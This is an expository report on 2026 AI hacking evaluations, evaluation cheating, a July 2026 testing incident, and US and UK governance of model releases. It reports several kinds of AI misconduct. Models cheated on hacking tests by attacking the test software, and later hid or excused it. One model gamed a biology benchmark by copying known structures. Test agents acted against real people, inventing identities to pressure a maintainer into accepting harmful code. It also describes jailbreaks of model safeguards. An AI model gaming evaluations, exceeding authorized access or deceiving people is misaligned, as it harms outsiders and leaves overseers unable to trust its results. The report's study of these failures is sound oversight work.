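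OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as a sign that the gains extended beyond one company. A newer version of Mythos then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

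The Last Ones is an easy target. Its builders planted a series of weaknesses that lead to the goal, nobody defends the network, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access to them.

The institute then built a much harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on defending computer systems, helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, with many of the defenses of a well-run business and no deliberately planted route for attackers. The testers told each model to gain control of the research part of the network and gave it no hints, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened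 cyber range*. The results came out on December 1, 2026.

| Model | Range | Successful attempts | Progress or median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours and $429 |
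| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours and $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the staff had not seen in earlier ranges.

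Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security team was monitoring it or responding. The testers had also disabled one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The most serious flaw was a setup mistake that let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The result therefore applies to an intruder who is already partly inside the network. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test models from both outside and inside starting points.

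The mistake explains much less of the gap between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time, so the rise in ability between Sol and Astra is real even if the test overstates how dangerous Astra is. But the models might have done better with a larger budget, better software around them or a human guide. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

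Tests on real products gave less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

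Evidence from actual attacks is even more reassuring. The NCSC's annual review, published in November 2026, covers 337 incidents, and most of the successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the agency saw no real attacks in which AI had made a new class of attack possible. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result, because automating a familiar attack does not create a new class of attack. It could, however, let many more people carry out the familiar kind.

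### How long restricted access keeps a dangerous ability scarce

A government that restricts a company's closed model gains time only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable one. AISI measured that interval in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 single hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

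They trusted the comparison on ranges less because they had few ranges, and they could not say whether open-weight models would match the jump Mythos made in April. Price will not slow the spread. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress.

The next open-weight model, Kimi K3, arrived within weeks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to CAISI (2026). Its first complete success came only about three months after that of Mythos, but its average progress was about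 where Opus 4.6 had been in February, a gap of about five months.

The testers also had Kimi K3 try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Its safeguards did not block these attempts. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, which the leading models achieved for about half of the flaws. The two institutes produced a useful warning four days before the planned release of the weights, but neither had any power over Moonshot.

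Two studies from October 2026 tested whether restrictions work better in biology, where developers of specialized models usually publish the weights. Some developers leave data about dangerous viruses out of the training so that the model never learns it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by training protein language models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. These models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict words.

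Leaving the viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their performance on other tasks. The effect grew with model size, so it might be larger in future models. But further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model. Someone would still need the right data and some skill in training models. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, the retroviruses, so even without further training, the filter gave much weaker protection against some other families.

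A developer can instead keep the model private and publish only a paper about it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach by asking four coding agents to rebuild three biological design tools. Each agent had the training data, twelve hours on one graphics processor and either the paper's abstract or its full text, but no internet access. All four agents matched a private molecular-design tool on its main measure, even from the abstract alone. On a well-known program for designing proteins, Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% of the original's score from the abstract and almost 110% from the full paper. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average.

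These figures exaggerate what the agents achieved. Muthupandiyan and colleagues scored each tool on one measure, which the agents could aim for but the original designers had no reason to. The agents may also have remembered the published code of two of the tools from their training. An outsider might also be unable to get the tools' training data. But a developer who relies on secrecy to prevent misuse of a dangerous tool should assume that a detailed paper gives away part of the secret.

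GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it. The institute's 2025 overview called the time gained an "adaptation buffer". Four months is enough to repair many software flaws but rarely enough to develop a vaccine, so biology has a greater need for controls that do not depend on keeping a model secret, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

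### Tests that age, run out of budget or reward cheating

Mythos first solved The Last Ones in April, and by August at least four closed models and Kimi K3 had done so. Models solved Zero Energy at least as quickly. In April the government reported that the institute's estimate of how long models' abilities take to double had fallen from eight months to four, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. At that rate, models would become about 2.4 times as capable in the five months it took to build Zero Energy, so testers have to design tests that are much too hard for the models that exist when they start. When two models solve a test on every run, as both Astra models did, the test can compare them only on time and cost.

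Scores still depended on the computing budget, as they had in 2024, so a rule that depends on a score must also state the budget. Testers cap the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached its limit of 100 million. Through most of 2025 the institute's limit for a single hacking task was 2.5 million. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy, so it would probably have scored zero under the old limit. The software around a model also matters, and AISI found that an improved version reached the same score with about 13% of the tokens. AISI has since reported that raising the caps also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

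Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI counts it as cheating when a model reaches its goal by an action that is outside the task or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating attempted it in some hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, The Decoder reported. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The true rates may be higher because the staff searched the records with another language model, which misses some cases.

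More capable models did not cheat more often, so training probably matters more than ability, but they may get better at hiding their cheating. When asked about their cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The staff read the records of their published tests by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results. Manual review takes time and does not always work. Cheating seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

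In the study of biological tools, Sol appeared to match the most complex tool almost perfectly, but it had returned copies of known protein structures instead of building a program that designs new ones. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found this by comparing its designs with a public database. The score alone would have suggested a dangerous ability that the model had not demonstrated.

### The testing incident of July 2026

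On July 28, 2026, the British institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They found that AI agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organizations on the internet. Seven models had made 122 attempts at the test, and in 10 of those attempts an agent had taken unauthorized action. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

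In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of finding the problem, contacted the people affected and found no evidence of real harm. It published its account, but the government did not make staff available for comment when Scientific American covered the story in *AI agents went rogue again*.

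The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. This does not fully explain their behavior, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or forbidden it.

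This is some of the best evidence so far that losing control of an AI agent is a practical risk, a subject the American center's 2025 mandate left out. But the evidence is limited. The unauthorized actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used. AISI also could not say when the agents understood that the people were real. Policymakers can draw a firmer lesson from the failure of containment, since a human reviewer's caution, not a technical barrier, prevented the worst outcome.

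AISI could have anticipated part of this. A week before the discovery, it had described an earlier test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. In that test, the model used an outside service on the open internet to try to reach the institute's own systems. Some of the July runs also combined a faulty task with open internet access. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.

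Staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute is adding finer controls on what agents can reach, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that a task can be solved as intended. It is auditing past tests and planned an independent review with METR. The Zero Energy runs were done with the internet off. Testing offline is safer but less realistic, since a real attacker has the internet. Unless the finer controls work, tests may underestimate some abilities.

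Private laboratories have had the same trouble. OpenAI's models breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four versions of Claude got into other organizations' systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. After the July incident, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that developers need real-time oversight and cannot rely on finding out afterwards.

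### What the findings led to

Developers have repaired many of the weaknesses that testers found. OpenAI says it checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier internal and external testing. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. Voluntary testing probably works best for such weaknesses because a company can repair them without giving up a release.

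Crossing a capability threshold has had less effect on releases. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for hacking if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Sol was below that level, but OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it, and the Astra models' performance on Zero Energy comes close to that description. Both models are available to the public, with safeguards. The safety of that decision depends on how well the safeguards hold, which Zero Energy did not test.

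On April 15, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the cabinet minister Liz Kendall cited the institute's tests in an open letter urging company boards to discuss cyber risks regularly. American officials went further and began to control model releases. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh warned that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He expected open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

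The NCSC told organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, repair flaws within hours, and take old systems offline if nobody can maintain them. Haigh said the advice was not new, only more urgent. Organizations with old equipment and little money will find it hardest to follow. The government can help some of them directly. By October, two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems.

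On October 12, AISI published a statement on best practice for frontier AI companies, setting out the technical practices it considered most urgent. It offered to develop them with industry, but no company has to adopt them. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the government's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Ministers were still considering whether to require reports of serious AI incidents, and she noted that the duty might fall on the organizations that suffer an attack rather than the companies whose models carried it out.

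## 2026: the United States controls releases and sidelines its testing centre

By October 2026 the United States had forced two AI models off the market and held back a third, while British ministers were still considering whether to put any new duty on AI developers. The US government did this without a new law, under a president who had promised to remove rules on the industry. Most of the officials responsible worked in the White House, the Treasury and the security agencies. The government's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had little influence on the decisions.

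### From the Mythos alarm to the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and it soon became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a whole company network. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and governments, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could use it for defense.

The administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had tried to limit how the Pentagon used its models (Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). In March the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a term usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two sides went to court (Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). After that, outsiders could suspect that any official action against Anthropic had a motive other than safety.

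In April, the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the testing center after four days. Hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher, was part of the reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy, replaced him.

In May the center seemed to be gaining ground. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. The agreements gave officials no power to block a release, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that the reviews could still affect how and when a model reached the public. Within weeks, White House officials had the center remove the announcement from its website.

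Trump hesitated over an executive order on early government access to models. The White House invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it, while some people in the industry wanted 14. On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical order that reduced the limit to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A commentator quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a fairly major win for the administration's safety contingent and a loss for the accelerationists around David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar.

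The text of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process with four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building falls into that class.
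3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out interpreting the order as authority for a mandatory license. Just Security pointed out that he could not have required one, because the order invoked no existing law that would allow a permit system and the courts would have blocked it.

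The process is narrower than the safety policies of 2023 because it covers only hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice in making a virus but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it. The order does not mention the testing center, which had worked on biology as well as hacking since its founding. The center's parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role through the Commerce Secretary. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* cited reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies in charge of AI.

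Around the time of the signing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, some of their colleagues resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. OpenAI also lobbied to preserve the center.

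### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had the company's strongest safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

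Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had got around the safeguards. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they then spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily, but a source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes and had not been told earlier of a national security threat (Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*).

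At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The department can also impose a license requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

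Rozenshtein considers this plausible but awkward. A model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer in Paris uses Fable, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Instructions for a cyberattack might also count as controlled technology, but that would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters failed. Regulators have also not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export.

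On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, writing in a letter that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for them to do so (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

| Who lost access | To what | For how long |
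|---|---|---|
| The public, including Americans | Fable 5 | 19 days |
| American organizations on the government's list | Mythos 5 | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Two weeks for Mythos 5, 18 days for Fable 5 |
| Glasswing partners abroad | Mythos 5 | Anthropic was still negotiating their access on June 30 |

Including the last group in the ban is the hardest part to explain as a safety measure. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a complaint by Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, that many allied governments already relied on Mythos to look for security flaws.

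### What officials said the danger was

The June 12 letter gave no details of the danger, and officials published none later. The public heard explanations secondhand. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the technique, but nobody explained the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company and that it blocks access from China.

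Other explanations did not involve Amazon's discovery. Some people told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic had added 150 organizations to Project Glasswing on June 2, and the Washington Post reported that this had put the company on course for a conflict with the administration. Officials may have had the order ready before Fable came out, according to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*.

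Almost all the technical evidence that became public came from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, more than 100 security experts and technology executives also asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that Fable was good at finding flaws but not uniquely good.

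Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because its best product was off the market. The testing center could have provided a neutral judgment. According to Anthropic, the center's staff tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But the White House had told the center to stop publishing, so the public learned of the testers' view from Anthropic.

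### The case for acting without a published test

Officials had some good reasons to act as they did. Fable was already public, and if the jailbreak had been serious, attackers could have used it while the government wrote a standard. An export-control letter takes effect within hours. Officials may also have had classified evidence, and a full description of the technique would have taught it to others. The Center for AI Safety argued that if people could easily jailbreak Fable, the risk might be large enough to prompt intervention if it came from any other technology. The pressure also led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

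Officials also blame Anthropic for the export controls. They had told the company that its release would be the first test of Trump's June 2 order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Decoder reported a complaint that Anthropic had not waited for the planned clearinghouse, which might have approved the release. This complaint is weak because, under the June 2 order, the clearinghouse coordinates the repair of software flaws and has no role in approving models. The agencies also had until August 1 to design the review process, so Anthropic did not yet have a procedure to follow.

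The need for speed justifies acting before the evidence is complete, but not going nineteen days without any public account of the danger, which officials could have given without helping attackers. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a technique by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes and how easily other people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score near zero for added ability and low for breadth. A government could publish scores like these, and the score at which it would act, while keeping the technique secret.

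Because there was no published level, Anthropic learned what would satisfy officials only through two weeks of private talks. According to DW, it agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council points out that these private terms give the next company no clear guidance.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. If the danger was the ability that Amazon had demonstrated, officials left several other models with that ability on the market while taking Fable away from the defenders who used it. Nobody outside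 the government knows what other danger, if any, the order was meant to address.

The episode is therefore good evidence that a government hostile to regulation will stop a model when it becomes worried enough, but there is little evidence that the stop made anyone safer. With a published test, officials could still have set a bad threshold or ignored it, but Congress, the courts and other companies could have seen whether the decision followed from the test.

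### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody can read

Two weeks later, OpenAI complied with a request from the same officials and limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners until the Commerce Department cleared a wider release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", and the company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Adam Conner's essay for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that OpenAI's consent was hardly free because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner also thinks that the government's control over standards, early access and release dates amounts to a license in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

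*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, warned that the restrictions would slow American innovation and help Chinese firms sell competing models abroad. Sol's thirteen-day delay is too short to support much of this. The Fable shutdown is better evidence, because a foreign hospital or bank that builds its systems on an American model now knows that Washington can switch the model off overnight.

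Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The think tank and advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook does not work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook", as quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). In September the group's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework. Free-market critics were also unhappy, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

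A Semafor columnist agreed that the secrecy inspires little confidence but suspected that officials had little to hide, because the science of evaluating these models is as young as aviation was in the 1920s. He may be right, but if the tests are immature, that is a reason to show them to more experts, as the British institute did when it published the bugs and doubtful comparisons in its early work.

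Some of the framework's content has leaked. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it does not cover open models, so it does not apply to Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. This exclusion follows from the framework being voluntary, because the government can't expect a developer in a rival country to volunteer. The exclusion also limits what the process can achieve, because in mid-2026 the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

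Outsiders cannot check how the framework selects models. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger, whether a published computing threshold or a classified test, should only decide which models get further evaluations and checks on changes that developers make after training. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

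Conner's last question matters most to Britain, whose institute depends on early access to American models. American officials have asked to test new models before Britain does. If Britain only has to wait, it loses some days of testing. If the framework forbids sharing, the institute could lose access to the models altogether.

### The American center and the British institute

The center tested models throughout this period. It apparently examined Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, Politico listed seven officials who took part in the first discussions of the shutdown, and none were from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the shutdown. Transformer credits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles with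 getting the model restored.

Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting head (SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). The publishing halt had at least one exception, the July assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese model. In the autumn the administration renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI.

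By November, officials at the center had begun reporting informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The White House had already planned to bring over three of the center's senior officials, who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

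Some observers think the move could give the center more prominence and money. That is possible, since its distance from the president did not increase its influence in June. But testers who answer to the president's aides will find it harder to report that a model he wants released is dangerous, or that a model he wants withdrawn is not. As long as the center's reports stay secret, outsiders will not know whether this affects the findings.

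| | American center | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million from Congress, plus half of a two-year $10 million loan | Roughly $80 to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Public reports on models | Almost none since June 2026 | Regular |
| Place in government | Part of NIST, reporting informally to the White House | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre; its technology chief advises the prime minister on AI |

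The Associated Press puts the center's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer counts the loan and finds that Britain spends almost six times as much. Britain has also committed an extra £120 million. The United States therefore spends far less on testing its own companies' models, the strongest in the field, than Britain, which has to ask for access to them.

Transformer also notes that the safety reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's June models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American center found. However, the American center may have found problems that it was not free to publicize, and it has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano.

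The companies and British ministers listened to the British institute because of its greater expertise, but Britain had no say in what Washington did. The institute helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them before the launch, and the June 12 order then barred British users from the model.

### The September accord

On September 29, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord based on what he called "tremendous self-policing". The companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the agreement morally binding, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

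For two months the promises had no dates. On December 3 officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the White House announced a schedule, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will put internal controls in place, including checks that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
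- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The checks on models getting into other systems bring back concern about loss of control, evidently because of the summer's incidents. That concern had almost vanished from American policy in 2025. Board reviews may also help, since a director who has read an auditor's warning cannot later claim ignorance.

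Under the accord, the companies choose and pay the auditors. As of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The Associated Press notes that companies can restrict what independent evaluators see or stop using them, and Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing still plays if companies hire their own testers. The accord sets no capability threshold at which a release must stop, even if an auditor finds a dangerous ability. The January dates for control standards and board reviews, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), are for setting up a process. State law may do more than the accord to enforce the promises if companies include them in the safety frameworks that California requires them to publish.

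### What the bills in Congress would let the government block

Several people on different sides of the June dispute want Congress to create a proper power to stop a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said days before the shutdown that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks, based on an outside assessment and with protection against political favoritism. Conner wants a temporary power for the president, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Atlantic Council wants a law because the next president can undo an executive order.

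The bills that have advanced furthest would mostly do other things.

| Bill | Where it stood | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026 | Foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Before the House Science Committee in late June | Nothing; it writes the testing center's role into law and raises its funding to $20 million |
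| Great American AI Act | Draft for discussion, June | No model directly; frontier companies would need an auditor licensed by the center |

The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. That would give an order like the June 12 one a firmer legal basis without requiring a test, a threshold or an explanation.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would make it harder for an administration to sideline the center, though it would not require anyone to follow the center's advice. Lawmakers wanted to give the center more money, but House rules limited the bill to a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill also orders a study of moving the center out of NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic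 growth.

*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan dated the same day as Trump's June order, goes further. It would move the center out of NIST and authorize $100 million for it, more than either estimate of the British institute's yearly budget. The center would license private organizations to audit frontier models. A company would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore its advice. The draft would also override state AI laws, too broadly for most Democrats, which in Transformer's view all but ended its chances in the current Congress.

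Trahan also co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, whereas Trump's order relies on the NSA and other security agencies. Conner sees both this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at some of the safeguards he wants. Senator Sanders demands a pause and a ban, which would stop far more than any single release.

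Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects Congress may do little until a more capable model frightens people or someone gets hurt. Until Congress acts, Lutnick's June 30 letter remains the clearest statement of where Anthropic stands. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or it decides the company has not kept its commitments.

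## 2026: governments begin to choose uses

Officials in Washington spent much of 2026 arguing over whether companies could release particular models. After the Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 Sol, no official had to say what people should use it for. Supporters of steering complain about this gap, and in the same year British ministers began spending money to fill it.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued on the radio in October that the main political divide is between people who are passive about AI and people who shape it, rather than between those for and against it. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* quotes him asking, "are you passive in the face of AI, or are you actively shaping it". He saw passivity on the left, among people who would leave other countries to build AI, and on the right, among people who would let "tech barons" do as they like.

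Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, had said something similar in March, when she rejected leaving AI "to the market alone". But she also promised the fastest adoption of AI in the G7, according to HM Treasury's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic 'big choices'* (2026). That promise does not shape how AI is used, because a country can adopt AI quickly with any mix of uses, including bad ones.

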